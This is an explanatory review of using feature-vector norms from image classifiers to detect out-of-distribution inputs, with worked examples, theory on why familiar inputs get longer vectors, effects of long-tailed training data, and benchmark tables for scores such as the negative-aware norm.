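# Feature-Vector Norms as a Signal for Out-of-Distribution Detection, and How Class Imbalance Affects Them

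## Feature vectors, unfamiliar inputs and unequal class sizes

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognising inputs of a kind that a model never learned to handle. An image classifier trained on ten kinds of object gives one of its ten labels to every picture, even one of an eleventh kind, and often with high probability. In-distribution (ID) inputs come from the same distribution and classes as the training data, while OOD inputs come from another distribution and usually show none of the training classes.

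Just before a classifier picks a label, it represents the image as a list of numbers called the feature vector. The length of this vector, the feature norm, is often greater for in-distribution (ID) inputs than for out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs. This difference is called the norm gap, and a detector can use it by flagging images with short feature vectors as OOD.

Unequal class sizes can make feature norms a less reliable signal of unfamiliar inputs. A medical archive may hold thousands of images of a common disease and a few dozen of a rare one. Anudeep and Sundaresan (2026) note in *MARVEL*, a study of medical images, that feature norms often correlate with class frequency. If a rare disease gets short feature vectors merely because the network was trained on few examples of it, a detector that relies on vector length will report a known disease as unknown.

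### From an image to a class score

Most experiments on this subject use a ResNet, a type of convolutional network. Its convolutional layers slide small filters over the image and record how strongly each filter responds at each position. Batch normalisation then subtracts a running mean from each channel of responses, divides by a running standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and shift. A ReLU then replaces negative values with zero. After many such rounds, the network averages each channel over all positions to produce the feature vector h, the output of the penultimate layer. This vector has 512 numbers in a ResNet-18 and 2,048 in a ResNet-50.

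The last ReLU ensures that no coordinate of h is negative. The activation ratio is the share of coordinates above zero after this ReLU, and it depends on the batch normalisation just before it. Shin and Chung (2024) point out in *Representation Norm Amplification for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Long-Tail Learning* that values below the running mean become zeros (ignoring the learned shift). The vector is longer when more coordinates are active or their values are larger.

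A final linear layer turns h into one unnormalised score per class, the logit:

z_c = w_c·h + b_c

Here w_c is the weight vector of class c and b_c its bias. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities that add up to one:

p_c = exp(z_c) / Σ_k exp(z_k)

The classifier predicts the class with the largest probability, which is also the class with the largest logit.

### Norm and direction

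Any feature vector other than zero splits into its norm, ‖h‖ = √(Σ_j h_j²), and its direction, h/‖h‖. This is the L2 norm, the default throughout; the L1 norm is the sum of the absolute values. Feature normalisation means dividing h by its norm so that only the direction remains. If θ_c is the angle between h and w_c, the logit becomes

z_c = ‖w_c‖ ‖h‖ cos θ_c + b_c

The factor ‖h‖ is the same for every class, so with zero biases it scales all the logits equally and cannot change their order.

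Suppose a classifier has two classes with weight vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) and no biases. The feature vector h = (4, 3) has norm 5 and direction (0.8, 0.6). Its logits are 4 and 3, so the softmax gives class 1 a probability of 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or 0.73. Doubling the vector to (8, 6) doubles the norm to 10 without changing the direction. The logits become 8 and 6, and the probability of class 1 rises to 0.88. Halving the original vector instead lowers the probability to 0.62. The classifier predicts class 1 in all three cases, but its confidence rises with the norm.

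Biases can break the rule that scaling a feature vector leaves the predicted class unchanged. If class 2 has a bias of 1.5, the original vector yields logits of 4 and 4.5, so the prediction is class 2, but the doubled vector yields 8 and 7.5, which changes the prediction to class 1. Shin and Chung state the rule for logits without biases, and use it to support the idea that the norm can carry information about how familiar an input is without changing the predicted class.

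### Scores and thresholds

A detector gives each input x a score S(x) and compares it with a threshold λ. If higher scores mean less familiar inputs, the detector flags x as OOD when S(x) ≥ λ. The norm-based version uses S(x) = −‖h‖, where h is the feature vector. The user rarely knows which unfamiliar inputs will turn up, so *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (Liu et al., 2020) sets the threshold using only ID data, at a level where the detector accepts a high fraction of ID inputs.

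The definition of an unfamiliar input is partly a convention. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark of about 40 detection methods, defines it by class, so a blurred photograph of a dog is still in-distribution for a classifier trained to recognize dogs. The benchmark also separates near OOD inputs, which resemble the training classes, from far OOD inputs, which do not. For a classifier of animals and vehicles, photographs of bottles and apples are near OOD, and images of house numbers are far OOD. ImageNet has a thousand classes, and similarity in meaning gives no clear line between near and far, so Zhang and colleagues divided the datasets by how hard their images were to detect as OOD.

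Norm-based scores compete with five standard ones:

- Maximum softmax probability: max_c p_c, low for OOD inputs. This is the usual baseline.
- Maximum logit: max_c z_c, also low for OOD inputs.
- Energy: E = −log Σ_c exp(z_c), high for OOD inputs.
- Mahalanobis distance: the distance from h to the nearest class mean, measured relative to the spread of the training features. With class means μ_c and covariance matrix Σ, its square is min_c (h − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ_c).
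- Nearest-neighbour distance: the distance from h to its k-th nearest neighbour among the training features.

The first three scores differ in how strongly they reflect the norm. In the example above, doubling h moves the maximum logit from 4 to 8 and the energy from −4.31 to −8.13, but the softmax probability, which cannot exceed 1, rises only from 0.73 to 0.88. Liu and colleagues explain this by showing that the logarithm of the maximum softmax probability equals the energy plus the maximum logit. For ID inputs the energy tends to be lower and the maximum logit higher, so the two partly cancel. In one of their examples, a network gave a CIFAR-10 image a softmax probability of 1.0 and a picture of a house number 0.99. The energies were −11.19 and −7.11, far enough apart for a threshold to separate the two images.

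### Measuring a detector

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that the score ranks a random ID input and a random OOD input in the right order. Guessing gives 50%, and perfect separation gives 100%. *Out-of-Distribution Detection on Graphs* (2025) counts ties as half. AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold or on which group is labeled positive, as long as higher scores indicate the positive group.

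Zhang and colleagues obtained these AUROC values, in per cent, from a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet-1K:

| Score | CIFAR-10, near OOD | CIFAR-10, far OOD | ImageNet-1K, near OOD | ImageNet-1K, far OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 88.0 | 90.7 | 76.0 | 85.2 |
| Maximum logit | 87.5 | 91.1 | 76.5 | 89.6 |
| Energy | 87.6 | 91.2 | 75.9 | 89.5 |
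| Mahalanobis distance | 84.2 | 89.7 | 55.4 | 74.3 |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | 90.6 | 93.0 | 71.1 | 90.2 |

Energy has a stronger theoretical case than softmax, and on ImageNet it did about four points better on far OOD inputs but almost the same on near ones. Nearest-neighbour distance led on CIFAR-10 but did worse than the softmax baseline on near OOD inputs for ImageNet. The best score on one benchmark may not be the best on another, and the same caution applies to scores built from the norm.

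The second common measure, FPR95, is the false positive rate at the threshold where the detector catches 95% of the positives. A lower value is better. FPR95 depends heavily on which class counts as positive, and papers differ in which one they use.

Liu and colleagues treat ID inputs as positive, so their FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs that the detector accepts when it accepts 95% of ID inputs. The survey *Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) defines it the same way. Most work on long-tailed data treats OOD inputs as positive instead. In *Partial and Asymmetric Contrastive Learning for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Long-Tailed Recognition*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) define FPR95 as the share of ID inputs that the detector wrongly flags when it correctly flags 95% of OOD inputs. Shin and Chung also count false positives among ID inputs.

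The two definitions of FPR95 can give very different figures for the same detector, so results that use different definitions cannot be compared. Suppose a test has 100 ID and 100 OOD images. Ninety of the ID images come from common classes and have longer feature vectors than any OOD image; the other ten come from rare classes and have shorter ones than any OOD image. The AUROC is 90%. To accept 95 ID images, the detector needs a threshold so low that every OOD image passes too, so FPR95 by the first definition is 100%. It can catch 95 OOD images while wrongly rejecting only the ten rare-class ID images, so FPR95 by the second definition is 10%.

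The type of training data doesn't reliably show which convention a paper follows either, so the only safe course is to read each paper's definition. *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich, 2018) uses mostly balanced data and treats OOD as the positive class, and Zhang and colleagues do the same. *OpenMIBOOD* (2025), a benchmark of medical images, also names OOD as the positive class, but it measures FPR95 at the point where the detector accepts 95% of ID data. Two papers from May 2026 still differ. *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* counts accepted OOD inputs, while *What Information Matters?* counts rejected ID inputs.

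### Long-tailed training sets

In a long-tailed training set, a few classes (the head) have many examples and many classes (the tail) have few. The imbalance ratio is the size of the largest class divided by the size of the smallest. Researchers usually build such sets by discarding images from balanced ones so that class sizes decrease exponentially (Udayangani, Dolatabadi and colleagues, 2025, *Exploiting Inter-Sample Information for Long-tailed Out-of-Distribution Detection*).

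CIFAR-10 has 50,000 small training images, 5,000 in each of ten classes. Its long-tailed version, CIFAR10-LT, normally has an imbalance ratio of 100, meaning the largest class has 100 times as many images as the smallest. The airplane class has 5,000 images, each later class has about 60% as many as the one before, and the truck class has 50. CIFAR100-LT applies the same ratio to a hundred classes, from 500 images down to 5. ImageNet-LT is a long-tailed subset of the thousand-class ImageNet-1K.

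The ID test sets are balanced: Wang and colleagues use the original CIFAR test sets and the ImageNet validation set, and later papers generally do the same. The three smallest classes of CIFAR10-LT make up under 3% of the training images but 30% of the ID test images, so a detector that rejects tail classes entirely will score badly. For the CIFAR sets, the OOD test images come from six collections: textures, house numbers (SVHN), two collections of scenes (LSUN and Places365), Tiny ImageNet, and whichever CIFAR set the network did not train on. For ImageNet-LT, Wang and colleagues assembled 50,000 images from 1,000 other classes.

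Class imbalance makes out-of-distribution detection harder. When Wang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR10-LT instead of CIFAR-10, the AUROC of the maximum softmax probability fell from 85.86% to 72.28%. Part of that fall may be due to less training data rather than imbalance, since CIFAR10-LT has only about a quarter as many images.

### Outlier exposure and logit adjustment

Researchers had separate methods for handling unfamiliar inputs and rare classes before they studied the two problems together. These methods interfere with each other when used to train the same network.

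Outlier exposure (OE) deals with unfamiliar inputs. Hendrycks and colleagues show the network auxiliary outliers, extra images from outside the training classes, and train it to give every class the same probability on them. With C classes, ID images x with label y, and auxiliary outliers x′, the loss is

L = mean over ID images of [−log p_y(x)] + λ · mean over outliers of [−(1/C) Σ_c log p_c(x′)]

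The first term is the ordinary cross-entropy loss. The second is smallest when every class has probability 1/C. The weight λ (unrelated to the detection threshold) was 0.5 in the image experiments. The outliers must not overlap with the OOD test data, or the test would only measure how well the model recognizes examples it was trained on. FPR95 here counts ID inputs that are wrongly rejected. On CIFAR-10, OE cut the FPR95 of the maximum softmax probability from 34.9% to 9.5% and raised its AUROC from 89.3% to 97.8%.

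Those gains came from experiments with balanced classes. Hendrycks and colleagues noted that the training target could be the class frequencies instead of equal probabilities when classes are unequal in size, but they found equal probabilities good enough for their data. In the experiments of Wang and colleagues, OE reached an AUROC of 96.68% after training on CIFAR-10 but 89.92% after training on the imbalanced CIFAR10-LT, where it was still far better than the plain softmax baseline.

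Menon, Jayasumana and colleagues (2020), in *Long-Tail Learning via Logit Adjustment*, use logit adjustment (LA) to handle rare classes. They aim to minimise the balanced error, which is the average of the per-class error rates. The best classifier for this goal does not depend on how common each class is. By Bayes' rule, it ranks classes by P(y|x)/P(y), the ordinary class probability divided by the class frequency. For logits, dividing by the class frequency means subtracting log π_y, where π_y is the share of class y in the training set.

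One can subtract this term from the logits of a finished network. The alternative is to build the correction into training, with the loss

L = −log [ exp(z_y + τ log π_y) / Σ_c exp(z_c + τ log π_c) ]

where τ is usually 1. The sign flips because the added term accounts for class frequency during training, which leaves z_c itself free of it. At test time the classifier simply picks the largest z_c. Subtracting log π_c again at that stage would correct twice, and Menon and colleagues advise against it.

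For example, if there are only two classes, with the head class 100 times as common as the tail class, and their logits are equal on a tail-class image, the ordinary loss is log 2, or 0.69. The adjusted loss is log 101, or 4.62, which gives a much stronger push to raise the tail logit above the head logit. In tests by Menon and colleagues, the adjusted loss lowered the balanced error from 27.16% to 22.33% on CIFAR10-LT, from 61.64% to 56.11% on CIFAR100-LT and from 53.11% to 48.89% on ImageNet-LT.

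The derivation assumes that each class has the same image distribution in training and testing. *Long-Tail Learning with Foundation Model* (2023), which also gives the loss its other name, balanced softmax, questions this assumption for tail classes because a few training images cover little of the variety in the test images, and no offset to the logits can make up for that.

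## Why familiar inputs tend to have longer feature vectors

Researchers noticed the norm gap years before anyone tried to explain it. Their explanations account for much of what experiments show, but none proves that an unfamiliar input must have a shorter feature vector than a familiar one.

### Early reports

An early hint came from face recognition. In *L2-constrained Softmax Loss for Discriminative Face Verification*, Ranjan, Castillo and Chellappa (2017) observed that clear frontal faces had long feature vectors, while blurred faces at extreme angles had short ones. They sorted the entries of a face collection by norm and tested how well a network could tell whether two entries showed the same person. The network did best when both norms were above 150 and very poorly when both were below 90. All the images were faces, so the norm reflected image quality rather than unfamiliar content.

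Dhamija, Günther and Boult (2018), in *Reducing Network Agnostophobia*, were the first to apply the idea to OOD inputs. They trained a small network on handwritten digits and limited its feature vector to two numbers, so that every image became a point on a plane. When they tested it on characters from the Devanagari script, the characters often landed closer to the origin than the digits. The two groups still overlapped a good deal, and the network assigned most of the characters a high softmax probability for some digit. Dhamija and colleagues then designed a training loss, Objectosphere, that increases the difference in length.

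*Open-Set Face Recognition with Maximal Entropy and Objectosphere Loss* (2023) reports that the feature norms of known people and strangers also overlapped considerably in a standard face recognition network.

The norm can help detect OOD inputs even when the network is trained without class labels. In *CSI*, Tack, Mo and colleagues (2020) used contrastive learning, which trains a network to give similar vectors to altered copies of one image and dissimilar vectors to different images. They found that a vector's norm and its cosine similarity to the vector of the nearest training image were surprisingly good at detecting OOD inputs. Their basic score multiplies the two.

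In *Open-Set Recognition*, Vaze and colleagues (2021) trained a convolutional network on six of the ten CIFAR-10 classes and, during training, measured the feature norms of test images from all ten. All the images had similar norms at the start, but the norms of the six known classes then grew much more than those of the other four. Later work found the same pattern on larger or finer-grained data. In *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition*, Wang, Vaze and Han (2024) found it in photographs of bird species. In *Circumventing Magnitude Collapse via Modular Two-Stage Open-Set Recognition*, van den Bergh, Bisgin and colleagues (2026) found it in networks trained on parts of ImageNet.

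### Cross-entropy rewards length

The oldest explanation starts from the training loss. For an image with label y, the cross-entropy loss is

L = −log p_y = −z_y + log Σ_c exp(z_c)

Since z_c = w_c·h + b_c, its gradient with respect to the feature vector is

∇_h L = Σ_c p_c w_c − w_y

Gradient descent pushes h the opposite way, towards the weight vector of the correct class and away from the average of all the weight vectors, weighted by the network's current probabilities. (Training really changes the weights of the earlier layers, so this is only the direction in which the loss pushes h.)

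To see the effect on length alone, write h = r u, where r is the norm and u the direction, and set the biases to zero. The slope of the loss along the direction of h is then

dL/dr = (Σ_c p_c z_c − z_y) / r

The sum is an average of the logits. If the network classifies the image correctly, z_y is the largest logit and the average is below it, so the slope is negative at every length. Lengthening the vector therefore always lowers the loss, which approaches zero without reaching it. For a misclassified image the slope can be positive, in which case shortening the vector lowers the loss.

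The two-class example from earlier shows both cases. The feature vector (4, 3) gives logits of 4 and 3. If class 1 is correct, the loss is 0.31, and doubling the vector lowers it to 0.13. If class 2 is correct, the loss is 1.31. Doubling the vector raises it to 2.13, and halving the vector lowers it to 0.97.

Ranjan and colleagues argued in 2017 that a network reduces its loss by lengthening the vectors of easy faces and neglecting the hard ones. Vaze and colleagues added that the loss pulls uncertain training images towards the origin, and that a network is likely to treat an image of a new class as uncertain too. The whole argument about OOD inputs depends on this last step, which doesn't follow from the mathematics because the loss contains no term for images outside the training set.

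How much length does high confidence take? Van den Bergh and colleagues derive a length that is always enough. With C classes, the probability of class c exceeds 1 − ε whenever

‖h‖ > [log((1 − ε)/ε) + log(C − 1)] / m

where m is the margin by which class c beats its nearest rival for a feature vector of length 1, again without biases. With ten classes, a probability of 0.9 and a margin of 0.5, a norm of 8.8 is enough. If the margin is 0.25, the figure rises to 17.6. Weight decay, a standard technique that shrinks all the network's weights slightly at every step, tends to keep the margin small and so makes length more useful. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a shorter vector may also reach the same probability.

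Van den Bergh and colleagues also trained networks with an extra output class for auxiliary outliers. Cross-entropy then rewards long vectors for the outliers just as it does for ID images. The outliers still had shorter vectors, which the researchers call surprising. This suggests that the reward for length only partly explains why ID images have longer vectors.

Park, Chai and colleagues (2023) raise a more direct objection in *Understanding the Feature Norm for Out-of-Distribution Detection*. When they trained a network with weight decay, the norms of both ID and OOD images fell during training, but the two groups still separated. The gap therefore cannot depend on ID vectors growing longer. Vaze and colleagues also used weight decay, but their ID norms rose, so whether the average norm rises or falls seems to depend on the set-up.

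The objection rules out the simple version of the cross-entropy argument but not a relative version. Suppose all norms start near 20, and training reduces them to 12 for ID images and 7 for OOD images. Weight decay may be shrinking all the vectors while the loss keeps the ID vectors from shrinking as much. But this version doesn't explain why the loss wouldn't have the same effect on OOD vectors, since every image passes through the same weights.

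### The norm as the confidence of a hidden classifier

Park and colleagues propose that the feature norm measures the confidence of a second classifier hidden inside the network. At the penultimate layer, this classifier's logit for class c is s_c·h, where h is the feature vector and s_c is the class's weight vector w_c with each weight replaced by its sign (+1 if the weight is positive, −1 otherwise).

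The same idea works at an earlier layer. For any one input, each ReLU either passes a value on unchanged or replaces it with zero, so the rest of the network amounts to multiplying by a matrix. The hidden classifier at that layer uses the signs of the matrix's entries. Unlike the final weight matrix, this matrix changes from input to input.

Their Theorem 3 relates the hidden logits to the L1 norm. For every class c,

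0 ≤ ‖h‖₁ − s_c·h ≤ ‖h‖_∞ · ‖sign(h) − s_c‖₁

Here ‖h‖_∞ is the largest coordinate of h, and the sign of zero counts as −1. No coordinate of h is negative, so the L1 norm is the sum of all the coordinates. The hidden logit for class c adds the coordinates with positive weights and subtracts those with negative weights, so the L1 norm exceeds the logit by twice the sum of the subtracted coordinates. If training matches the active coordinates to the positive weights of the correct class and the inactive ones to its negative weights, this difference is zero and the L1 norm equals the hidden classifier's largest logit.

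Take a feature vector with three coordinates, h = (3, 0, 1), and two classes:

- Class A has weights (0.9, −0.4, 0.2), so its signs are (1, −1, 1) and its hidden logit is 3 − 0 + 1 = 4.
- Class B has weights (0.1, 0.8, −0.5), so its signs are (1, 1, −1) and its hidden logit is 3 + 0 − 1 = 2.

The L1 norm is 4, the same as the hidden logit of class A. The signs of h are (1, −1, 1), which match class A exactly, so the error bound for that class is zero. For class B the true difference is 2 and the bound is 12, so the bound can be very loose.

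The theorem describes familiar inputs better than unfamiliar ones. Suppose an OOD image produces h = (0, 3, 3). Both hidden logits are zero, so the hidden classifier has no confidence in either class, but the L1 norm is 6, which is larger than the familiar image's. Low hidden confidence guarantees a short vector only if the signs align. Training aligns them for training images but does not guarantee the same alignment for OOD images.

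To bridge this gap, Park and colleagues assume that an OOD input's hidden confidence is sufficiently small. Their corollary states that its norm is then smaller than that of every ID input. They rely on earlier theory for the claim that OOD confidence is low under certain regularity conditions. The example shows that low confidence is not enough, since scaling (0, 3, 3) changes its norm but leaves the hidden logits at zero. The corollary also needs something like sign alignment on the OOD input. So the theorem explains how a norm can act as a confidence score, but it remains an open question why that score should be low for unfamiliar inputs.

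The theorem is also stated for multilayer perceptrons, plain networks without convolutions. This restriction matters less at the penultimate layer, where the inequality holds for any network that ends in a ReLU and a linear layer. Whether the signs line up has to be tested by experiment. In a five-layer perceptron trained on CIFAR-10, Park and colleagues found that the hidden classifiers grew more accurate and more confident during training. The mismatch in signs and the difference between the norm and the largest hidden logit both fell, though not exactly in step.

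### Five ways to label the same images

If the norm measures the confidence of some classifier, it should help detect OOD images whatever the classes are. Park and colleagues tested this by training a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 images under five labelling schemes. They scored images by the L1 norm of the feature vector and used six OOD collections, including CIFAR-100, house numbers and textures. They compared the OOD images with ID images from both the training set and the test set.

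| Labels used in training | Does the norm separate OOD images from training images? | Does the separation extend to ID test images? |
|---|---|---|
| The true classes | Yes | Yes |
| A separate class for each image, with altered copies | Yes | Yes |
| A separate class for each image, without altered copies | Yes | No |
| Random binary labels | Yes | No |
| One label for every image | No | There was none to extend |

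A network trained on random labels still gave its training images longer feature vectors than OOD images. Random labels have nothing to do with what an image shows, so the network could only memorise which label went with each image. A norm gap can therefore arise without the network learning to recognise objects, as long as it learns to tell its training images apart. When every image had the same label, the network did not need to tell them apart, and no useful gap appeared.

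Memorisation did not help with new images, however, and these are what a detector must handle in use. The separation extended to test images only when the images sharing a label had something in common, either the same kind of object or the same original photograph. A network can then learn features that also respond to new images of the same kind. The push towards longer vectors therefore spreads to inputs that share features with the training images, which answers part of the question left open by the cross-entropy argument.

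Park and colleagues also linked detection to a quantity they call the entropy of activation. For one coordinate of the feature vector, let q be the fraction of ID images on which it is above zero. Its entropy is

H = −q log q − (1 − q) log(1 − q)

A coordinate's entropy is highest, at 0.69, when it is active on half of the images. It falls to 0.20 when the coordinate is active on 5% of them, and to zero when it is always on or always off. The argument for a link relies on the hidden classifier. To raise the correct logit, training increases a coordinate on images of classes with a positive weight on it and decreases it on images of classes with a negative weight, so a useful coordinate switches on and off from class to class. With only one class, training does not push it to switch.

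Average entropy rose during training under the four schemes with more than one label, and higher entropy went with better detection. With a single label, Park and colleagues found no consistent relation. Deeper layers gained more entropy and also gave better OOD detection. These results are correlational, and the entropy is calculated from ID images alone. It measures how fully a network uses its coordinates on familiar data, but doesn't explain why an unfamiliar image would produce smaller values in them.

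### Missing features and the familiarity hypothesis

Dietterich and Guyer (2022) offer a more concrete reason in *The Familiarity Hypothesis*. A network learns to detect patterns that help it tell its training classes apart, such as wheels or fur. An unfamiliar object has fewer of these patterns, so fewer of the network's feature detectors respond strongly. Their hypothesis is that the maximum logit picks out new objects mainly because familiar features are absent, and much less because the network detects anything new. The same reasoning applies to the norm, since a weak response means a small coordinate in the feature vector.

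Their simplest evidence is that, in a network trained on six CIFAR-10 classes, images of those classes had about ten coordinates above 1 on average, while images of the other four classes had about six. They also present plots in which new classes gather in the middle of the feature space and known classes form clusters further out. *Feature Space Singularity for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2020) shows similar plots. It analyses how OOD features concentrate during training and uses the distance from the point of concentration as a score. Such plots are weaker evidence about length than the count is. Several use methods that reduce many dimensions to two without preserving distances from the origin, so vectors in the middle of the plot need not be short.

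The count depends on the threshold. Dietterich and Guyer note that the difference doesn't hold for the smallest activations, and Park and colleagues found that ID images had a lower activation ratio (fewer coordinates above zero) than OOD images. The two findings are consistent if a familiar image activates a small set of coordinates strongly and an unfamiliar one activates a larger set weakly. Park and colleagues' negative-aware norm builds on this difference.

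Dietterich and Guyer tested whether the missing features belong to the object or to its background. They trained a classifier on eight kinds of object, including birds, boats and trains, and held out seven others, including cats and buses. They then took test images in which each object's outline was known and blurred everything inside the outline. If blurring lowers a feature's activation on average, the feature responds to something in the object, and they call it a presence feature. They call it an absence feature if blurring raises the activation.

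They then measured how much each type of feature lowered the logit of an unfamiliar image, compared with the average for the predicted class. For the image with the lowest maximum logit, presence features with positive weights accounted for a drop of 6.23, absence features with negative weights for 1.11, and all other object-related features together for 0.18. Across all 857 unfamiliar images, presence features with positive weights produced nearly all the variation in the score. This is good evidence about logits but less direct evidence about norms, because a logit weights each coordinate by its relevance to one class and the norm does not.

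Dietterich and Guyer also derived three predictions from the hypothesis and tested them:

- Hiding a familiar object should make it look new. Blurring the known objects lowered the AUROC of the maximum logit from 67.1% to 54.0%, close to guessing.
- Training on additional classes should help, because it creates more specific features. They took ten CIFAR-100 classes as known and another ten as new, then trained with and without the remaining 80. The extra classes raised the AUROC from 75.7% to 88.6%.
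- The maximum logit should beat the Mahalanobis distance, which uses every feature for every class. It did so on all five of their benchmarks, by 88.3% to 59.7% on CIFAR-10.

The third result has other possible explanations. Nearest-neighbour distance also uses every feature, yet it beat the maximum logit on CIFAR-10 in the OpenOOD results. The Mahalanobis distance may perform poorly because it handles short vectors badly. *Mahalanobis++* (2025) describes a test in which this score accepted more OOD inputs as their feature vectors were artificially shortened, and accepted all of them at about half the original length.

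The extra classes also increased the average activation from 0.34 to 0.51. Dietterich and Guyer attribute this to cross-entropy, which requires a very high logit for the correct class. The two explanations are therefore compatible, because the loss favors strong responses and strengthens those to features of the training classes. After the extra training, the unfamiliar images still produced fewer strong activations than the familiar ones.

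If detection depends on missing features, it should fail when an unfamiliar image contains many familiar features. Dietterich and Guyer give the example of a photograph with a known object beside a new one. The known object activates its usual features, and the detector misses the new one. Detection can also fail when a new class closely resembles a training class. *From Coarse to Fine Grained Open Set Recognition* (2024) calls this the "familiarity trap", in which the classifier confuses the new class with a familiar one at high confidence. In Dietterich and Guyer's data, the unfamiliar images that were hardest to detect activated the positive presence features more strongly than known images did on average.

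### Norms in networks trained without labels

Self-supervised learning, which includes contrastive learning, trains a network without class labels. Most self-supervised methods compare the network's output vectors, called embeddings, by cosine similarity. This depends only on the angle between two vectors, so lengthening them doesn't reduce the loss. The contrastive loss used by Tack and colleagues also relies on cosine similarity and doesn't change with vector length, although they had suggested that it lengthens ID vectors because this is an easy way to reduce it.

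Draganov, Vadgama and colleagues (2025), in *On the Importance of Embedding Norms in Self-Supervised Learning*, give a better explanation, in which the extra length is a side effect of turning. Let z be the embedding of one altered copy of an image, and let φ be the angle between it and the embedding of another copy. The gradient that pulls z towards the other embedding is perpendicular to z and has size sin φ / ‖z‖. A step at right angles to a vector always makes it longer. With step size η, Pythagoras' theorem gives the new norm:

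‖z_new‖² = ‖z‖² + (η sin φ / ‖z‖)²

With η = 1 and an angle of 90 degrees, a vector of length 2 grows to about 2.06, and a vector of length 4 grows only to about 4.01. Growth slows as vectors get longer, but every update that turns a vector also lengthens it. Embeddings in regions that receive many updates should therefore end up longest.

Draganov and colleagues confirmed this in simulations. They trained a small network on artificial data from four classes and found longer embeddings where the data were densest. When they made the classes unequal, with about half of the examples in one class, about a quarter in the next, and so on, the frequent classes had larger average norms than the rare ones.

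They then trained models on CIFAR-10 with two common self-supervised methods, SimCLR and SimSiam. Norms were highest on the training images, slightly lower on the CIFAR-10 test images and much lower on CIFAR-100. The pattern was the same when they swapped the two datasets. The norm gap therefore doesn't require cross-entropy's reward for length, though that reward may well add to it in ordinary classifiers.

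The geometric argument treats each embedding as if it moved independently. In a real network, all embeddings come from the same weights, and Draganov and colleagues found that embeddings could shrink in SimSiam even without weight decay. With well-chosen weight decay, norms fell gradually during training, much as they did in Park and colleagues' classifier. These results again support only a claim about relative length, that familiar inputs tend to have longer embeddings than unfamiliar ones. Draganov and colleagues leave open what bounds can be proved relating an embedding's norm to the input's dissimilarity from the training data.

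They also found that norms vary for reasons other than unfamiliarity. Within a single dataset, a nearest-neighbour classifier was more accurate on images with longer embeddings. In the CIFAR-10 test set, where about 50 people had labelled each image, people agreed more often about the images with long embeddings. Familiar images that are hard to make out therefore also tend to have short vectors, as Ranjan and colleagues had found with blurred faces. A detector that flags short vectors as OOD will tend to reject those images too.

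## Detection scores built from the norm

A classifier already computes the feature vector h for every prediction, so a detector can use the norm of h with almost no extra computation. Most norm-based scores are post-hoc, meaning they work on a trained network without retraining it. Some use only the norm, while others multiply it by a measure of direction or confidence.

### The plain norm

The simplest detector calculates the L1 or L2 norm of the feature vector h and flags images with small norms as OOD. It needs no class labels or stored training features.

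The results vary widely. On a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, Park and colleagues obtained an AUROC of 92.4% with the L1 norm, against 90.7% for the maximum softmax probability. The norm fell below this baseline in two networks with more classes. In *Decoupling MaxLogit for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Zhang and Xiang (2023) reported an AUROC of 56.9% for the L2 norm in a network trained on CIFAR-100, against 76.2% for the softmax baseline. In *On the Importance of Gradients for Detecting Distributional Shifts in the Wild*, Huang, Geng and Li (2021) obtained 74.7% with the L1 norm in a 101-layer ResNet trained on ImageNet-1K, against 79.3% for the softmax baseline.

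Zhu and He (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Based on Subspace Projection of High-Dimensional Features*, found a similar drop with one network design and a special training loss. The L2 norm of a vector near the output gave AUROCs of 95% to 97% when they trained on CIFAR-10, but only 77% to 79% on CIFAR-100. They suggest that networks extract features less well when there are more classes, but CIFAR-100 also has a tenth as many images per class, which could matter just as much.

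Even the CIFAR-10 figures may overstate detection performance, because Zhu and He took their OOD images from resized versions of larger collections. Tack and colleagues had found that faulty resizing left artificial noise in two such collections, and that a simple measure of image smoothness could detect images from them without a neural network.

### The negative-aware norm

Park and colleagues propose a correction to the L1 norm that follows from their theory of a hidden classifier. In that theory, training lowers the coordinates that count against an image's class, but the ReLU stops them at zero. Zero coordinates add nothing to the L1 norm, so the norm does not reflect how many coordinates the network has switched off.

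Their negative-aware norm (NAN) takes the same feature vector and divides its L1 norm by the number of active coordinates:

NAN(h) = ‖h‖₁ / ‖h‖₀

Here ‖h‖₀ is the number of coordinates above zero, so NAN is the average size of the active coordinates. The vectors (4, 4, 0, 0) and (2, 2, 2, 2) both have an L1 norm of 8, but the first has a NAN of 8/2 = 4 and the second a NAN of 8/4 = 2. For the same L1 norm, NAN is therefore higher when a few responses are strong than when many are weak.

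The L2 norm already does this to some extent, since it is 5.66 for the first vector and 4 for the second. NAN goes further, but it no longer measures length. The vectors (4, 0, 0, 0) and (4, 4, 0, 0) both have a NAN of 4, even though (4, 0, 0, 0) is shorter by either norm.

Park and colleagues tested NAN on a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet-1K and a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. The table gives averages, in per cent, over four OOD collections for ImageNet and five for CIFAR-10. FPR95 is the share of OOD images that the detector accepts when it accepts 95% of ID images. The clustering score, SSD, clusters the training features and measures the Mahalanobis distance to the nearest cluster.

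| Score | ImageNet-1K, AUROC | ImageNet-1K, FPR95 | CIFAR-10, AUROC | CIFAR-10, FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 86.88 | 50.06 | 90.7 | 53.2 |
| Energy | 90.42 | 39.62 | 86.7 | 47.2 |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | 90.27 | 44.38 | 95.5 | 27.0 |
| SSD | 90.95 | 42.92 | 94.3 | 29.9 |
| L1 norm | 57.99 | 95.22 | 92.4 | 43.0 |
| NAN | 92.32 | 31.59 | 95.0 | 30.1 |
| NAN with nearest-neighbour distance | 92.99 | 29.26 | 95.8 | 25.1 |
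| NAN with SSD | 93.42 | 27.51 | 95.7 | 24.3 |

Park and colleagues found that NAN did better on ImageNet than every other single score they tested. Without the division by the number of active coordinates, its FPR95 was 95.22%, about what a detector would get by guessing. They conclude that most of the signal distinguishing ID from OOD images on ImageNet comes from the inactive coordinates.

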